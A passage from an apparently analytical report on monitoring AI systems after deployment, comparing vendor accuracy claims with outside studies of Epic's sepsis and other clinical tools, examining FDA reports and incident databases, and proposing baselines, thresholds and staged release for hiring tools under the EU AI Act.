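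A vendor with good records can learn a lot about its system's effects. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used data from pymetrics, a company whose recommendations influence hiring at many employers, to test for unequal selection one position at a time. If a tool recommended only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could still be equal. No single employer could have run this test across the vendor's whole business.

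Privacy limits such sharing. A developer of a therapy chatbot would want to know how it responds to suicidal users, but those are probably the conversations that people least want a stranger to read. Removing names isn't always enough, since the time and details of a conversation may identify the person. The law may also require consent before a company shares logs that contain personal data. Anthropic's monitoring tool Clio deals with these problems by reporting general patterns of use, but a summary of a million conversations could easily leave out the few that went badly wrong.

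### What happened in hospitals

Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for a large share of US hospitals, also supplies tools that predict which patients will deteriorate, develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or miss an appointment. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of these tools, covering over 2.3 million patients, and compared the results with Epic's own figures.

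The tool's score is the chance that it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Tool | Epic's figure | Average in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
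| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool did about as well as Epic had reported, and the readmission tool came close. The sepsis tool did much worse. In one of the studies, at the alert level examined, it flagged only a third of the patients with sepsis, and 88 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Results also varied widely between hospitals. Across nine hospitals in a single study, the sepsis tool's score ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

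Some of the gap may reflect the choice of patients, since a few studies covered only people with COVID-19 or cancer, who may be harder to sort. But Patel and colleagues think researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, in which case the real averages are even lower. The sepsis comparison has no special patient groups, and they judge that it has no serious risk of bias.

Epic released the sepsis tool in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The earliest sepsis study in the review dates from 2021. The hospitals had the predictions and the patients' records all along, but somebody had to decide to compare them, so the delay had little to do with missing data.

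Epic has since produced a better version of its sepsis model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, after each health system had adjusted the model to its own patients. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or above Epic's claim of 0.83 to 0.86, which shows that a vendor's figures can be accurate.

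The system caught 60 percent of sepsis cases at an alert level of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Even at the right setting, roughly three-quarters or more of the patients the system flagged did not have sepsis.

The new version's score may also slightly overstate how well it works. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis partly because doctors had ordered certain tests and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. To check for this, they compared sepsis rates with earlier years and found no significant change. The data also start immediately after each site introduced the tool, so they can't show whether its performance declines over time.

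AI that reads scans shows a similar decline. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that commercial systems detected about 8 percent fewer of the bleeds in real use than in benchmark studies, which implies a fall from about 95 percent of bleeds to 87 percent. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) found that 52 percent of the results from one vendor's lung nodule tool completely disagreed with radiologists' reviewed reports, and another 32 percent partly disagreed. The radiologists may have been wrong in some of these cases, but the tool could be accurate only if they were wrong very often.

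All of these studies measured accuracy, which does not show whether patients do better. Few devices have been tested for that, according to the title of a 2026 article, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

### What regulators' records contain

American manufacturers must report to the FDA any deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their medical devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 devices that use AI. They found 943, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 percent of them.

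Most of the reports concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues do not conclude that these products are dangerous, because the FDA's database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate of reports per use, and the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. None of the reports gives the location of the event, and about a third give no date. Two reports recorded a death, and in both cases the family either said the device was not to blame or gave no sign that it was involved.

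A deeper problem is that the form is for reporting malfunctions. If a hospital's patients change, its AI system can start missing more tumours even though nothing has broken. A doctor who sees one missed tumour can't tell that more are being missed this year, because this kind of drift can be detected only by comparing many cases.

Low numbers of reported problems are hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 5.2 percent of AI devices had reports of harm or malfunction and 5.8 percent had been recalled, lower rates than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, since many of them only advise a doctor. People may also recognise a bad prediction less readily than a broken pump, and so report fewer of the failures.

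### Incidents that reach the news

Outside medicine, much of the evidence on AI failures comes from public collections of incidents. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) took 480 incidents dated 2020 to 2026 from one of these, the AI Incident Database, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They searched the reports automatically for keywords that suggested compliance with nine provisions of the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR) and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

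Of the 480 incidents, 77 percent showed no sign of the monitoring that the AI Act describes. Organisations detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits brought the other 456 to light. Among the 24, 87.5 percent showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3 percent of the rest.

That last contrast is much weaker than it looks. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that 24 is a small number and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. But they also used how a problem came to light as one of their signs of monitoring, so incidents that an organisation detected itself were bound to score well on monitoring. The 77 percent figure also has a weakness, because a newspaper article about a wrongful arrest may not mention the software company's monitoring programme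 even if it had one. It also doesn't measure lawbreaking, because the AI Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems probably don't apply yet.

We also can't infer from the figure of 24 in 480 how often companies catch their own mistakes. When a company notices a fault and fixes it the next day, no journalist writes about it, so the database would look the same even if companies had caught 10,000 other problems this way.

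Incident databases that rely on news reports cannot give rates of harm, because a rate needs a complete count of incidents and a count of uses, and they have neither. If a database held 40 reports about a chatbot with 500 million users and four about a hiring tool with 20 corporate customers, nobody could tell from these numbers which is more dangerous. If reports double in a year, the systems may have got worse, twice as many people may have used them, or editors may have become more interested in AI. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage".

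News coverage also favours harms that occur as a single event, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, over harms spread across many people, such as a tool slightly lowering the chances of thousands of applicants. Incident databases are still good for learning what kinds of failure are possible, which helps people decide what to monitor.

### What is easier with software

The provider of an AI system can log every use, while a team monitoring a river takes one bottle of water a month and has to estimate water quality between samples. If a hiring tool shortlists 20 percent of men and 15 percent of women, an employer needs about 900 applicants of each sex to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large supermarket chain might get that many in a week or two, whereas the river team needed more than five years of samples both before and after the opening date.

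Complete logs are less useful when an employer divides them by position, because some positions have few applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* included positions with as few as 30 applicants who had stated their race, and at that size only a very large gap between racial groups would be visible. Combining the logs can also be hard, because a modern AI system may run across many servers and several companies' software.

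People can also run two versions of a system on the same inputs. When the four health systems introduced Epic's new sepsis model, they kept the old one running in the background. Both versions assessed the same patients, and the new one did better at every site (the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84). The comparison needed no control hospital and no adjustment for a bad winter, because anything unusual about the patients affected both versions. The same comparison isn't possible for the pulp mill, because no one can observe the river with and without the mill at the same time.

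The same approach works before launch. A provider can run last year's CVs through a new version and see whose ranking changes, or change only the name on a CV and run it again. If the system can give different answers to the same input, the provider has to repeat each run several times. These tests don't show how rejected applicants would have performed, but they can catch many faults before they affect anyone.

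Finally, a provider that runs the software on its own servers can restore an earlier version within minutes, whereas removing a dam takes years. In practice, people often take much longer to switch versions. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model, three years after the company had released the better one.

Recalls of medical devices have been slow too. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 AI devices had been recalled, typically about 15 months after the FDA authorised them. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recalls of 60 devices. In November 2024, 59 percent of those recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that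 had been open for more than three years.

These figures probably make software look slower to repair than it is. Lee and colleagues left out updates that the manufacturer hadn't labelled as recalls, so many quick fixes are missing. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12 percent of devices that combined software with hardware, but for only 2 percent of software-only devices. One possible reason is that companies often repair pure software with an ordinary update.

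Quick replacement also depends on who runs the system. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer gets no logs from those computers. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

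## Which lessons from environmental and project monitoring apply to high-risk AI systems?

Five lessons apply: record a baseline before use begins, make predictions that can be proved wrong, tie thresholds to actions, have someone independent do the measuring, and make permission depend on the results. The EU's AI Act follows the lesson on predictions most closely, because it requires providers to declare how accurate their systems are. It is weakest on baselines, which it doesn't require. The biggest difference from monitoring a mine or a mill is that one user of an AI system often has too little data to detect the harm, so the supplier has to pool results from many customers.

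Writers on AI policy usually draw lessons from other industries. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) points to aviation, where manufacturers cannot certify their own aircraft, and to the surveillance of medicines after approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that such oversight often came only after a disaster. American law, for example, began to require approval of medicines before sale only after a drug called sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) draws on environmental impact assessment and concludes that who has to answer to whom matters more than what the report must contain. None of these works compares the environmental record on baselines, triggers and penalties with the AI Act. That comparison is new, and the analogy fails in several places.

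### One employer cannot see the gap

If a hiring tool shortlists 20 percent of men and 16 percent of women, an employer needs about 1,440 applicants of each sex to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the same kind of calculation as for the river index. An engineering firm that screens 600 people a year, half of them women, would need nearly five years to reach that number. After one year, it would have a 25 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the disadvantaged group were instead an ethnic minority making up a tenth of the applicants, the firm would need more than 12 years to have an 80 percent chance.

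A provider that sold the tool to 20 such firms and pooled their results would have 1,440 applicants of each sex in about three months. But the AI Act doesn't oblige customers to share their results. New York City's rules on hiring tools do let an auditor use data from other employers in some circumstances, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

Pooling data on ethnicity or health is harder in the EU. Under a rule that the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026, an employer may process such data to look for bias if this is strictly necessary, but it doesn't have to. It may not pass the data to anyone else. Each firm could probably send totals instead, such as "60 applicants, 9 shortlisted", as long as nobody could identify a person from them. The EU doesn't class sex and age as special-category data, so firms can share them more easily.

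Pooling can also hide a large gap at a single firm. Suppose the tool shortlists 20 percent of men at all 20 firms, and 20 percent of women at 19 of them but only 10 percent at the other. The pooled rate for women is then 19.5 percent, too close to the men's 20 percent for anyone to notice. The firm with the gap would probably detect it from its own data, because 300 applicants of each sex are enough to detect a difference that large 93 percent of the time. So the provider should look for small gaps that appear at every firm, and each employer should look for large gaps in its own data.

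### The baseline

No article of the AI Act requires an employer to record whom it shortlisted before it bought the tool. The closest requirement is Article 27, under which some users must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance tools, so an ordinary engineering firm is exempt. The bodies that Article 27 covers must describe the risks, but they can do so without measuring anything.

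This omission is serious because the results after launch can be the same whether a tool has helped or hurt women. Suppose the tool shortlists 20 percent of men and 16 percent of women. If the firm's recruiters used to shortlist 20 percent of men and 14 percent of women, the tool has made hiring slightly more equal, and switching it off would hurt women. If the recruiters used to shortlist 20 percent of both, the tool has hurt women.

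Baselines need a lot of data too. Detecting a 4-point gap created by the tool requires data on about 3,000 applicants of each sex from before the launch and as many from after it. One firm would need ten years on each side of the launch to collect that much, but 20 firms pooling their data would need only six months on each side.

The employer can still calculate a baseline for last year if it still has that year's applications and decisions, whereas the river team cannot go back and sample last year's water. But the employer's baseline goes out of date faster. For example, figures from before applicants used chatbots to write their CVs may be a poor guide to the people who apply now.

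### Predictions that can fail

The AI Act does fairly well here. Article 15 requires the provider to include the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the accuracy that users can expect and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups. Such a figure can turn out to be false, as Epic's did for its first sepsis tool. Before launch, the provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 9*. The Act doesn't explicitly require the provider to set such thresholds for monitoring after launch.

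The other weakness is that accuracy may be the wrong thing to predict. If a provider trains its tool to copy recruiters' past choices, and those recruiters favoured men, a tool that favours men just as much will score well on accuracy. The plan therefore needs a prediction about effects, such as "In every quarter, the tool will shortlist women at a rate at least 90 percent of the rate for men."

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that assessment after launch partly involves comparing real outcomes with earlier risk analyses. The environmental auditors tried to make the same comparison using vague impact statements. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends that researchers who run a trial of an algorithm adopt a remedy from medicine and publicly register the outcomes they will measure, the sample size and the method of analysis before they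 collect any data. A provider could file the same details with its regulator, which is no harder for software than for a mine.

### Thresholds and actions

Article 26 requires employers to suspend a risky tool, a stronger response than many environmental plans contain, but it sets no numerical threshold for suspension.

American practice includes a numerical threshold for possible discrimination but doesn't tie a required response to it. Under the federal four-fifths rule, a selection rate for one group below 80 percent of the highest group's rate is a warning sign of discrimination. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites this rule alongside New York's requirement to report "impact ratios", which make the same kind of comparison. New York employers must publish these ratios, but the city's law doesn't set a ratio at which they must stop using a hiring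 tool.

It would be a mistake to use a ratio of 0.80 as the trigger in a monitoring plan. If the true rates are 16 and 20 percent, the true ratio is exactly 0.80, and the measured ratio will be above the trigger about half the time by chance, however many applicants there are. A single firm would also get false alarms, since with 300 applicants of each sex, a fair tool would appear to disadvantage women in about 9 percent of years. If the plan is meant to detect a ratio of 0.80, the trigger has to be somewhat higher, and somebody has to apply it to pooled data.

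A fair tool can produce a low ratio if the men who applied had more of the required experience, so the first response should be to investigate. A false alarm does much less harm here than at a factory, because recruiters can read CVs themselves for a month, which is tedious but doesn't put anyone out of work. An early trigger is therefore easier to justify.

### The independent measurer

The AI Act leaves monitoring to the provider and requires no outside check of hiring tools before launch. The July 2026 amendments improve this slightly by allowing the AI Office to appoint independent experts and auditors to help monitor the systems it supervises. New York requires an independent auditor, but the employer or its supplier chooses and pays the auditor, much as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there.

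Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, give a reason customers won't fill this gap. In their mathematical model, a customer that would find it expensive to change suppliers monitors less, because it can do little about bad results. The supplier expects this, so it meets the visible requirements but puts less effort into preventing harm. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the supplier makes no effort. It is 0.37 when customers are locked in and nobody audits, 0.27 when customers can switch more easily, and zero when strong independent audits are added as well. These numbers are illustrative, so zero isn't a forecast. The order of the results is more useful, and it fits what happened in Gujarat, where honest measurement also led to cleaner factories.

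The Gujarat method would probably be cheaper for software. A regulator could assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and have them rerun a random fifth of the logged applications without site visits. The auditors would also have to check some employers' totals against personnel records, because rerunning the tool doesn't show whom the employers interviewed.

### Permission that depends on results

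This lesson needs the most adapting, because the AI Act doesn't require a permit for a hiring tool, so there is no permit to expire. New York's yearly bias audit is again the closest equivalent. But permission to use a tool depends only on having the audit, so an employer can publish a very poor ratio and keep using the tool.

Monitoring also depends on someone checking that it is done. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints poorly and its compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors in Australia and India found similar problems.

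Employers can set an expiry date themselves by buying the tool for one year and renewing only if the provider has delivered its monitoring results. Burnat and Davidson's reasoning implies that this works only if the employer could realistically leave the provider.

Job applicants could add some pressure. *A relationship and not a thing* stresses that people harmed by a US agency's decision can sue over the environmental assessment behind it. Under the AI Act, employers will have to tell applicants when they use a high-risk tool, and anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected breach. But applicants have no right to see the monitoring plan, so most will have little to put in a complaint.

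### A model plan

A plan for the hiring tool could be short. Suppose all 20 firms use it and together screen 3,000 people a quarter, half of them women. The indicator is the women's shortlisting rate divided by the men's, which the provider calculates from every firm's totals. The baseline is the same ratio for the year before each firm began using the tool. The provider predicts the ratio will stay at 0.90 or higher.

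| Threshold | Action | Deadline | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratio below 0.90 in one quarter | Find out which jobs, firms and software versions account for the gap, and tell every firm | 30 days | Provider |
| Pooled ratio below 0.85 over two quarters combined | Stop using the rankings until an independent auditor confirms that the provider has corrected the fault | 5 working days | Every firm |
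| One firm's ratio below 0.70 over a year | Examine the firm's settings and a sample of rejected CVs | 30 days | That firm, with the provider's help |
| A firm's totals do not arrive | Switch off the rankings for that firm | 30 days after the quarter ends | Provider |

A fair tool would set off the 0.90 warning in about 7.5 percent of quarters, or about once every three years. A tool with a true ratio of 0.80 would set it off 93 percent of the time. The 0.85 limit would catch that tool 86 percent of the time, and a fair tool would breach it less than once in 1,000 checks. This accuracy takes time, and in two quarters about 120 women would miss a shortlist that they would have made at the men's rate.

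The second action depends on the baseline. If the recruiters' own ratio used to be 0.75, going back to them would make things worse, so the firms should keep the tool while the provider corrects it. The vulture case shows why the plan also needs a general duty to act on serious harm that nobody predicted. A real plan would repeat the table for age and ethnicity, which would produce more false alarms.

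### Where the river comparison breaks down

The team monitoring a river can sample upstream for comparison. A hiring tool may have no equivalent comparison group, because once every large employer uses such a tool, all similar applicants have been ranked by one. Auditors can partly make up for this by changing a detail of a CV and running it through the tool again. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) bases an audit of individual decisions on this kind of test. Each CV is its own control, so even the firm with 600 applicants can run the test.

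However, this kind of test can miss indirect discrimination. In a lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, applicants say the software can reject people for "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. A test that changes only the name on a CV would not detect this, because the gaps stay the same. In June 2026 a federal judge let this claim and most of the others proceed (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday says the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications.

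The system is also more likely than a mill to change during the study. Under the AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. A provider that planned for routine updates could therefore make many of them without a new assessment. The monitoring plan should require a record of which version produced each ranking, and the provider should run the old version in the background for a quarter after each major update.

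Harm can also spread across so many uses that no single monitoring plan covers it. A recruiter might ask a general chatbot to rank CVs, for example. Under Article 25 of the Act, an employer that turns a general system to a high-risk purpose can become the provider, with all the provider's duties. The duty to monitor would then fall on a firm with 600 applicants a year and no other firm to pool data with. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends a model from medicine for monitoring AI systems in use, in which the regulator runs the reporting system. This would bring scattered reports together, but the regulator could learn little from a report of a rejection unless it also knew how many people applied.

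The last difference is scale, because a leaking liner pollutes one valley while a fault in a popular hiring tool reaches every customer on the same day. Claims Journal reports that, in numerous surveys, more than 80 percent of American employers used AI tools in hiring. Suppose an applicant has a 20 percent chance of making the shortlist at each of ten firms. If the firms decide independently, she has an 89 percent chance of making at least one shortlist. If all ten use the same tool and it gives the same answer every time, her chance stays at 20 percent. No firm's ratio would reveal this, because each firm still shortlists a fifth of its applicants.

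A shared fault does have one advantage, which is that a single correction can reach everyone too.

### Staged release

A provider that releases its tool in stages can create a control group it would otherwise lack. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, did this with an AI tool that advises clinicians. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", where it assessed their cases but showed them nothing. Penda could then compare what happened in cases where the tool gave a warning with what happened in similar cases where it would have given one.

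Penda also reviewed every adverse event during the study and found no case in which the tool's advice had directly caused harm. Observers in the clinics found that many clinicians' computer systems were so slow that the advice came late, a problem that the tests before launch had missed.

The 20 firms could draw lots to decide which ten start using the hiring tool at once and which ten wait a year. Each half would screen about 3,000 women and 3,000 men that year, roughly enough to detect that the tool had widened the gap between men and women by 4 points. A recession or a change in how people write CVs would affect both halves, so it wouldn't distort the comparison. In practice the firms would need somewhat longer than a year, because the gap also varies between firms for reasons unrelated to the tool.

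If customers object to a long wait, the provider can use shorter waves. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes a "stepped-wedge" design, in which every school eventually gets the software but at different times. Each school serves as a control until it starts. The provider can also make each wave depend on the results of the previous one, which restores something like phased approval without a permit.

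Shadow mode would help with the problem that employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. While a firm waits to use a hiring tool, the tool can rank applicants without showing anyone the result. Recruiters will hire some people whom the tool would have rejected, and a year later the firm can see how well they do the job. The firm still learns nothing about the people whom both the recruiters and the tool reject.

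The provider has to measure the same harms in the same way in both halves, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. Those guidelines also treat a difference in how many people drop out as a possible sign of harm. In hiring, if more women than men abandon an application when they learn that software will rank them, the shortlisting rates for the women and men who finish could still look equal.

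Staged release has two further weaknesses. People rejected by firms that have the tool will apply to firms that don't, so the tool also affects the control group somewhat. The comparison also ends when the last firm adopts the tool, though firms could continue it on a small scale by leaving a random 5 percent of vacancies to human recruiters.

### Should the law fix the triggers?

The case against fixed triggers is that there is no agreement yet on what to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical trials and aviation as models, but notes that AI changes quickly and that the right measure is more disputed than for a medicine or an aircraft. A ratio that legislators chose in 2027 might be a poor guide by 2030, and companies would still be designing their products to pass it.

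New York City's rules for hiring tools show how a required measure can miss bias. For tools that score applicants, an early version of the rules compared the average scores of different groups. The revised version compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither comparison can reliably detect bias. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the firm interviews only the top 200, and 180 of those are men, a man's chance of an interview is nine times a woman's.

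*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also found problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data. Both teams work for companies that check AI systems, so they have some commercial interest in more elaborate audits, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. The audits cover only race and gender (*Null Compliance*, 2024), so they would also miss the age and disability claims against Workday.

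New York's experience is evidence against fixing a bad measure, though, not against triggers, because the city never required any action based on the ratio. The city also replaced the comparison of averages before the law took effect, which shows that officials can correct a fixed measure if they are willing to.

The case for fixed triggers rests on American court rulings that rejected several environmental plans to monitor and then decide what to do, at least where the law protected a species. The AI Act leaves room for similar plans because its template for monitoring plans will be voluntary. A provider could promise to "review fairness regularly and take appropriate measures", which is hardly firmer than the smelt plan's provision that a working group could meet if it saw a need.

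The better rule would require every plan to specify an indicator, a number, an action, a deadline and a responsible party, but let the provider propose them. The provider could revise them once a year, before anyone saw the next year's data, and would have to report the old indicator alongside the new one for a year. Otherwise it could reset the baseline to include damage already done, as critics accused the Bureau of Land Management of doing at Pinedale. A provider might still propose something as weak as New York's median test, so the regulator would need the power to refuse proposals and enough statisticians to recognize weak ones.
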